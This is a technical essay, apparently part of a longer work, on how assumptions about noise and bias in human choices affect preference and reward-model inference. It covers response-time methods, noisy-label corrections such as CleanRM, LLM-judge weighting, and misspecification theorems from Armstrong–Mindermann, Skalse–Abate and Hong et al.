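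In *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision*, Clithero (2018) compared the drift-diffusion model with the logistic rule in two experiments. The drift-diffusion model predicted held-out choices more accurately in both. Clithero's conference abstract *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions* reports that the improvement was small when the items had very similar or very different values and substantial in between. This makes sense because choices between items of very similar value are nearly random, and almost any model can predict the choice when the values are very different.

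The improvement may also extend to new people. In the consumer experiments of *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, the drift-diffusion model beat a standard logit model by more when predicting choices by new consumers than when predicting held-out choices by consumers in the training data.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested their response-time method, which does not assume a drift-diffusion process, on two existing sets of choices between gambles. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, covering 20 pairs. The researchers inferred preferences from the 8 pairs that included one particular gamble, then predicted choices in the other 12. In the second, 30 people faced 10 pairs 20 times each, and the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the five gambles as the shared one. The method correctly predicted 76% of held-out choices in the first data set and 72% in the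 second. Standard models that assume a formula for utility and for noise reached at most 60% and 59%.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the new method adds response times and drops the utility formula. Comparing the new method with a ranking based only on how often people chose each gamble over the reference would show how much response times contribute.

The advantage was also less clear in predicting how often people would choose each option. To make these predictions, the method must assume that the noise has the same distribution in every pair. Suppose the man who picks soup over salad 80% of the time and over pasta 60% of the time takes three seconds to choose when his preference for soup over pasta is at its average strength. If he makes 91% of his choices of soup over salad within three seconds, the method predicts that he will pick pasta over salad 0.8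 × 0.91, or 73%, of the time. The logistic rule gives the same figure.

In the first data set, these predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, while the best standard model was off by 14. In the second, the errors were 26 and 19 points. No single standard model beat the response-time method in both data sets. The standard model with the smallest error in the first data set predicted only 58% of individual choices correctly, so which model looks better depends on the measure of accuracy.

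Response times are appealing for reward learning because labellers rarely see the same comparison twice. A single choice does not show how likely the person is to make it again, as Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference*. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times cost almost nothing to collect, and proposes a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the rewards.

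### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Researchers often test corrections for reward models by corrupting the training labels and scoring the trained model on uncorrupted ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol as swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, picked at random.

Random errors like these leave most labels right, and reward models trained on such labels still perform fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after training on uncorrupted labels, and 75.7% after training with half the labels replaced at random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the labels came from a simulated Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless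 versions. Training still followed the same scaling trend, but slightly less tightly. Correcting the estimates can therefore help only to a limited extent when errors are random.

Correction has more room to improve the estimates when some answers are mislabeled more often than others, which is the case *CleanRM* addresses. It uses three data sets in which individual chatbot answers have ratings, and turns each rating into a good or bad label. It sets aside 5% of the training labels as clean, flips some of the others with a probability that depends on the answer, and corrupts the validation labels in the same way. Only the final test set has entirely clean labels.

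The method first estimates the chance that each label is wrong, using the clean labels as a guide. It then changes the training loss to compensate. If a fifth of both good and bad labels are wrong, the corrected loss for a label is

(0.8 × loss for that label − 0.2 × loss for the opposite label) / 0.6

Averaged over correct and flipped labels, this equals the loss on the true label. The table shows what share of the variation in the clean test labels each kind of model explained. A negative number means the model did worse than predicting the average label every time.

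| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best other method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best other method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer made a large difference. Clean labels alone did not help much. On HelpSteer, the eight other methods that used them averaged 0.16, and the twelve without them averaged 0.17. The full method also improved the chatbots trained on its rewards. On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, one model's safety score was 0.79 with the full method and 0.67 with an uncorrected reward model.

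The choice of score also matters. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three data sets. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, against 0.076 for a method without clean labels. But absolute error is a poor score for probabilities because it rewards overconfidence. If the true chance is 80%, a model that predicts 80% has an average absolute error of 0.32, while one that predicts 100% has 0.20. Average squared error and log loss are both lowest when the model predicts the true probability.

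The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers created the noise themselves. The clean labels are the original ratings, which may contain errors and biases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses the same three data sets in a similar way, on the grounds that they contain little noise to begin with. These tests show that a method can undo errors of a known kind, but real labellers' errors may follow a different pattern.

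An analyst could, in principle, also use the corrected loss to score a model on noisy held-out labels. The score would then depend on the assumed error rates, which the analyst often wants to test.

### Biased labels and a language-model judge

A recent experiment by Horter and colleagues supports adjusting β. When the training data had three biased labels for every correct one, the chatbot answered most questions correctly only if a language-model judge set β for each comparison.

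An ordinary held-out test would have favoured the wrong model, because a reward model that always prefers the biased answer agrees with 75% of held-out labels, while one that always prefers the correct answer agrees with 25%. Identifying the better model requires checking both against the known correct answers.

The judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. On the larger data set, Horter and colleagues used

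β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

This gives a β of 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. In practice, the formula keeps the labels that the judge trusts and nearly discards the rest. The results for different mixtures of labels show how much this matters:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
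| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, each question has one label for the correct answer and one for the biased answer, so the labels don't indicate which is right. The trained model still answered 82.7% of questions correctly, close to the judge's accuracy of 82.2% on validation data. The information about which answer was right must have come from the judge. Adding more biased labels made the results worse.

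A test on the smaller data set supports the same conclusion. When the judge's scores reflected only whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, and not which answer was biased, the model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β.

The results do not show how well the method would have worked without the validation labels, which Horter and colleagues used to correct the judge and to choose the threshold of 0.4 and the steepness of 30. The correction reversed the judge's scores for biases on which it tended to be wrong, so a judge that was right only 20% of the time on a bias would become right 80% of the time.

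Results on the smaller data set suggest that reversing the scores is not essential if the judge is good enough. The judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time, so its scores needed no reversal. The threshold was the median score, which can be calculated without known answers. The trained model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% with a fixed β. However, the test set had only 21 questions, and the 8.3-percentage-point improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

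The experiment does not include a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. The result with evenly split labels suggests that such a model would do at least as well as the one trained on the 3-to-1 mixture. If so, the simulated human labels hurt performance, and the judge's verdicts only partly offset the harm.

Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores and concluded that the method is fairly insensitive to them. As the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, the ratio of helpful to harmful changes in β fell from 1.84 to 1.12 but stayed above 1. They calculated these ratios from the β values without retraining the chatbot. There were three biased labels for each correct one, so a small net advantage in β is not enough to reverse the majority, and the chatbot could fail well before the ratio reached 1.

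The experiment shows that a judge's knowledge can overcome a biased majority when that knowledge is incorporated through β. But it provides little evidence that β can be corrected this way when nobody knows which answers are biased, or that the correction would recover real labellers' preferences.

### A checklist for a fair test

1. State whether the model should predict the next choice, the preferred option or the strength of the preference, and use a score that measures it.
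2. Hold out whatever the conclusion must carry over to. If it concerns new people, hold out whole people, and do the same for new pairs, sessions or stakes.
3. Fit the noise level in the simpler model too. Beating a default β of 1 may only show that the default was wrong.
4. Give competing methods the same clean labels, response times and judge scores, and include a baseline that uses the extra information alone.
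5. Count every known answer used for calibration or tuning, and keep those examples out of the final test.
6. Report log loss or squared error alongside accuracy, with an estimate of the best possible score from repeated choices.
7. Calculate uncertainty across people as well as choices, since 1,000 choices by ten people are not 1,000 independent observations.
8. Include some test data that the suspected bias does not affect, such as choices with the order reversed or questions with known answers.
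9. Report results separately for the people and pairs that the correction changes most, including any for which it makes the predictions worse.

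## What a stable result proves

When a conclusion holds at every noise level an analyst tries, it does not depend on which of those levels is correct. The preference model could still be wrong, because the conclusion may depend on something she never varied.

From the analysis, the friend choosing between two grocery upgrades learned that his decision depends on the lapse rate and not on β. He also learned the lapse rate at which it changes and which lapse rates do not fit the tea drinker's choices. But these findings assume that she chooses by the logistic rule with some lapses, and he needs other evidence that she does.

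Stability is evidence for a model only if a wrong model would have been less likely to produce it. When one β applies to every choice and data are plentiful, every positive β gives the same ranking whether or not the model is right, so the analyst could have predicted a stable ranking before collecting any data.

### A perfectly stable mistake

Suppose 80% of people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and that all of them want to give the correct answer. They therefore value the correct answer more than the wrong one. An analyst who infers their preferences from their choices would get these estimates:

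| β | Lapse rate | Value of the correct answer minus value of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.77 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.95 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −2.57 |

Every estimate has the wrong sign, and assuming more noise makes the error larger. Statistical tests would not catch it. If people preferred the correct answer and erred only through logistic noise or lapses, there would be less than a one in a billion chance that at least 80 out of 100 would choose the wrong one. The analyst would therefore report a highly significant preference for the wrong answer at every assumed noise level.

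The analyst could find the problem by adding a default to the model. The inferred preference reverses once the default towards the wrong answer exceeds 1.39 in log-odds. Anyone who knows the rules of probability can tell that the true default must be larger than that. If the question were which of two chatbot answers is better, nobody could look up the right answer, and she would need separate evidence of the default's size.

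### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst cannot avoid such mistakes by considering every possible bias and choosing the simplest explanation of what people do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which contains all her biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

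Their Theorem 1 shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer does not help identify her reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Suppose a woman makes tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends, without exception. Three very simple explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

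| How she chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| She follows the timetable whatever she values | Nothing |
| She always does what she values most at that moment | Following the timetable |
| She always does what she values least at that moment | Breaking the timetable |

A more sensible explanation might be that she likes tea for its taste, needs coffee to get through her children's weekend football, and plans her shopping badly. This explanation takes longer to describe than the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any compatible pair generates the timetable, so no pair can be much shorter than the timetable. The explanations in the table add only a few instructions to the timetable's program, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.

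An analyst could reject these three as absurd, but she would still have to deal with reversed preferences. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is the observed behaviour. A person who wants the opposite of everything we think she wants, but chooses as if those wants were reversed, is therefore almost as simple to describe as the sensible version.

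Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Their claims apply to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. Still, a language designed to favour the right answer would depend on the same assumption about people, built into the language itself.

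Even so, people infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from behaviour alone. An analyst who varies β from 0.5 to 2 also makes such an assumption, since every planner in that range chooses better options more often than worse ones. Her results will be stable partly because this assumption excludes every planner that could overturn them.

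### Why an error in β is unusually harmless

Theorem 1 allows any planner, however strange. Skalse and Abate have studied the more practical question of what happens when the assumed planner is nearly right. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions over time. Their version of the logistic rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor.

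In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate ask when an algorithm that assumes this rule will still infer the right reward from unlimited data. They use two standards. The inferred reward might recommend the same best course of action as the true one, or it might rank all courses of action in the same order, including those that involve chance. The results are:

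| What the analyst gets wrong | Is the best course of action still right? | Is the whole ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The shape of the noise, with the best action still the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| A bias that makes a worse action the most likely | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The consequences of actions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

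According to Theorem 3.2, errors in β do not change the ranking, but any other kind of error can. A ranking of gambles depends on the ratios between rewards, and ignoring lapses changes those ratios while an error in β does not. The Linda problem belongs in the third row of the table.

A yes-or-no standard cannot distinguish a slightly wrong ranking from a terrible one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They first remove any differences that can never affect the ranking, then scale each reward function to length one. The distance is half the length of what remains when one is subtracted from the other:

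d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s stands for the standardised reward. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank everything, including gambles, in the same order and 1 if they rank everything in the opposite order. For a single choice between drinks, standardising means subtracting the average value from each value and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. Suppose juice, coffee and tea are worth 0, 0.69 and 2.08. Doubling the values gives a distance of 0. Changing them to 0, 10 and 11 keeps the drinks in the same order but gives a distance of 0.31, because the ranking of gambles changes. An even chance of tea or juice is better than a certain coffee under the original values but much worse under the new ones.

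Skalse and Abate describe rewards that are 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which would still be a serious error.

Let f be the analyst's model of how rewards lead to behaviour and g the way people really behave. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
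2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between them is also at most ε;
3. f can produce every behaviour that g can produce;
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most. It requires any reward that perfectly explains the behaviour under the analyst's model to be close to the true one.

An error in β passes this test even when ε is zero, but an error in the discount factor, however small, fails it for every ε below 0.5 (Theorem 4). The second result contradicts Skalse and Abate's own expectation in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

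Suppose a woman can walk straight home or stop at a shop on the way, and we change any reward function by adding 95 for entering the shop and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later. If a reward one step away counts for 0.95 times as much as an immediate one, the changes cancel, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 therefore cannot tell the old and new functions apart. But if the true factor is 0.90, the later loss counts as only 90, and the new function favours the shop by 5 more than the old one did. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the amounts are larger. With a true factor of 0.949, adding 4,750 and subtracting 5,000 also makes the new function favour the shop by 5 more.

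Such rewards seem unlikely, since few people love entering a shop about as much as they hate leaving it. Theorem 4 shows that no guarantee covers all reward functions, but it doesn't show that most inferences fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might restore a guarantee, provided the true reward is not among them. Discounting hardly matters when a person picks between two drinks she will have immediately, but it matters far more for saving, dieting or steering a robot.

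They prove a similar result for errors about the consequences of actions (Theorem 5). Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right, and is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal slip, which also averages 1. A person who knows the floor is slippery would steer the same way under both. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight right, the first function rewards the move and the second punishes it.

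By Theorem 3, tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking in any continuous model, including the logistic rule. At β = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, but neither would mind much if she got the wrong drink. The distance measures the share of the available benefit that a person might lose, and here the available benefit is small. An analyst who is worried about serious mistakes should therefore check the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

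### Why a wrong β did harm in simulations

The theorem that the ranking stays the same despite any error in β assumes unlimited data and rewards that can be rescaled freely. The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues had neither, so their finding that overestimating β made robots perform worse does not contradict the theorem.

Setting β too high when there is little data gives a single mistake too much weight, as in the earlier example with two candidate rewards. More data would reduce the problem as long as the rewards could still be rescaled.

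A prior can even make the ranking depend on β. Suppose A beats B in 9 comparisons out of 10, C beats B in 800 out of 1,000, and the analyst has a standard normal prior for each preference difference. The most probable values, with B at zero, are:

| β | A, with 10 comparisons | C, with 1,000 comparisons | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.38 | C above A |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | A above C |

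The prior lowers A's estimate more because A has fewer comparisons, and the effect is stronger at a lower β, where the same choices imply larger differences. If A had won 900 comparisons out of 1,000, it would rank first at both values of β. Rankings therefore need a sensitivity analysis over β unless the model has no prior or penalty, or has so much data that the prior hardly matters.

More data cannot make up for a restriction on the rewards. Because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the reward function, the algorithm could compensate for a wrong β only by changing the ratios between rewards. Skalse and Abate's general result (Corollary 1) allows for this by requiring the transformed reward to stay within the permitted set. The theory and the simulations are therefore consistent, and an analyst can tell which applies by checking whether her model fixes the size of the rewards.

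### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Skalse and Abate, although they also begin with a negative result. They measure error in the model of human behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same. They measure error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

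Their Theorem 2 covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the model but leads to a squared reward error of more than half the largest possible. In the proof, each observed action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the error does not require uncharacteristic actions.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers bring more reward. Suppose she picks 0.9. Under the logistic rule, this is evidence that θ is high. But she might have a quirk that makes her a billion times as likely to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9 if θ is below 0.001. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk barely affects her behaviour overall, but it makes her choice strong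 evidence that θ is almost zero. As they point out, someone would have to design this quirk around the data, so nobody should expect to see it in practice.

Theorem 3 rules out such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then, averaged over possible data sets,

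squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

Improving the model of human behaviour therefore lowers the upper bound on the reward error. Suppose the tea drinker's true preference difference is 1 and the analyst assumes β = 1. The model predicts that she picks tea 73% of the time, but she picks it 80% of the time because her true β is 1.39. The KL divergence is 0.013. If the analyst knows that the difference lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the upper bound on the typical error is 0.49. The actual error is 0.39, since the analyst infers a difference of 1.39. If the difference could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the bound would be 3.7, because the logistic curve is nearly flat when one option is far better.

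The condition is also harder to meet than it sounds, because it must hold in each situation separately. A choice between two options gives no information about features that both options share, so even the logistic rule fails the condition in any such choice if the reward has two or more unknown parameters. Requiring the condition to hold only on average over many varied questions would be more realistic.

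Hong and colleagues also apply the theorem to errors in the discount factor and find that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound on the divergence is 40, which is too large to be useful. The result still shows that the reward error shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches the correct value, if the other assumptions hold.

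Their experiments were encouraging. In three small gridworlds and a spacecraft landing game, smaller errors in the assumed model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a program to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. But each intermediate model was a mixture of near-perfect play and the correct answer, so each step brought the model closer to the truth by design. Researchers usually improve a model of people by correcting one bias at a time, which doesn't guarantee that each step brings it closer to the truth. Each test also had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad.

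Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of this work. They object to the squared distance because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea are close but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same one. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Finally, they consider strong log-concavity opaque because Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves list all three as limitations.

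The assumption of a unique reward explains most of the disagreement. In the shop example, many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and an error in the discount factor matters because it changes which ones fit. If the analyst already knows everything about the reward except one number, that knowledge rules out those alternatives. Hong and colleagues' optimism is therefore justified for narrow tasks with few unknowns, but much less so for open-ended questions about what people value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies both problems together, similarly concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate either one, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

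### Varying the whole noise distribution

A stable result is more meaningful when the analyst has varied more than one parameter. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, show how to vary the entire distribution of the noise. They designed the method for economic models that predict the effect of a new policy. These models use the noise distribution both to estimate preferences and to predict what people would do, so a wrong assumption about it can distort both steps.

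The method works as follows:

1. Choose a default noise distribution, such as the logistic.
2. Consider all distributions whose divergence from the default is at most δ.
3. Keep only those that, together with some set of preferences, reproduce the observed choices.
4. Find the smallest and largest predictions that remain.
5. Repeat with larger values of δ.

Christensen and Connault show that the search over infinitely many distributions reduces to a convex optimisation with a small, fixed number of unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. As δ grows, the range of predictions approaches the range the data would imply with no assumption about the shape of the noise.

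Suppose someone improved the coffee by 1. With logistic noise and β = 1, the tea drinker's preference difference would fall from 1.39 to 0.39, so she would choose tea 60% of the time. If the noise can have a KL divergence of up to 0.02 from the logistic, she could choose tea anywhere from 49% to 69% of the time. For comparison, 0.02 is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. With no limit on the divergence, the range would be 0% to 80%, because her choices so far do not show whether she usually prefers tea by more or less than 1.

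The analyst can use the same approach to find the break-even point for lopsided noise, which is the skew at which a majority becomes misleading. If the tea drinker chooses tea 80% of the time but has no average preference for it, her noise must diverge from logistic noise by at least 0.47, as much as a coin that lands heads 94% of the time diverges from a fair one. If she chooses tea only 60% of the time, a divergence of 0.05 is enough. An 80% majority is therefore much safer than a 60% one. The analyst could not learn this by varying β, and neither figure depends on β as long as it is positive.

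The analyst still has to decide what value of δ is plausible. Christensen and Connault note that the distribution of the noise is often untestable, so more data may not help with that decision. Their method also takes the rest of the model as given. If the tea drinker does not know there is coffee in the cupboard, no noise distribution that averages zero will represent her situation correctly.

### The case for simple noise models

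Analysts still have reasons to use the logistic rule. Assuming that people always choose the best option is far worse, since Skalse and Abate found that this assumption is not robust to any misspecification. The logistic rule still identifies the best action under any noise that leaves that action the most likely. It also has only one noise parameter, β, and fitting β in simulations reduced the harm from several biases even though it described them incorrectly. A detailed model of the wrong bias may do worse than the logistic rule.

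In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list further points in the rule's favour. Researchers can apply it to many kinds of behaviour, including spoken instructions, and can derive it from a model in which a person spends energy to find out which option is best. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any kind of noise can explain how people choose. People are sensitive to how a question is framed, give too much weight to losses and misjudge small probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complicated for anyone to solve exactly, so people rely on shortcuts.

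One response is to add each known bias to the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this depends on psychologists having found all the important ones. Another is to learn the biases from data along with the preferences, but then Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time, memory and attention. A model based on this idea gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. It might also rule out reversed preferences, because people who use their limited time well would not work hard to get what they least want.

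This is a promising way to choose among explanations, but it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. They argue that some assumption about people must come from outside the data, and resource rationality is such an assumption. They also criticized a related approach, which explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They wrote that it would be extremely difficult to carry out and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution favors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version avoids that assumption by starting from a person's own goals. However, it requires an estimate of how much effort thinking takes that person, and if the estimate is wrong, the inferred preferences may be wrong too.

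Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even with a better noise model. A person choosing between political freedom in a poor country and material security in a repressive one may have no overall preference, because she has no common scale on which to compare them. If a survey makes her choose, the logistic rule will still assign a number to each option. Those numbers might be stable at every β even though there was no preference to measure. A defender of simple models could reply that people make trade-offs in most everyday choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare their values. An analyst can find out whether her task is of this kind by letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

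Resource rationality also makes a testable prediction about the Linda problem. If people choose the wrong answer because working out the probabilities takes effort, more of them should choose correctly when they have more time and a reward for being right. If 80% still chose the wrong answer after thinking carefully, a model that treats careful decisions as more reliable would produce the same error as the logistic rule, with higher confidence.
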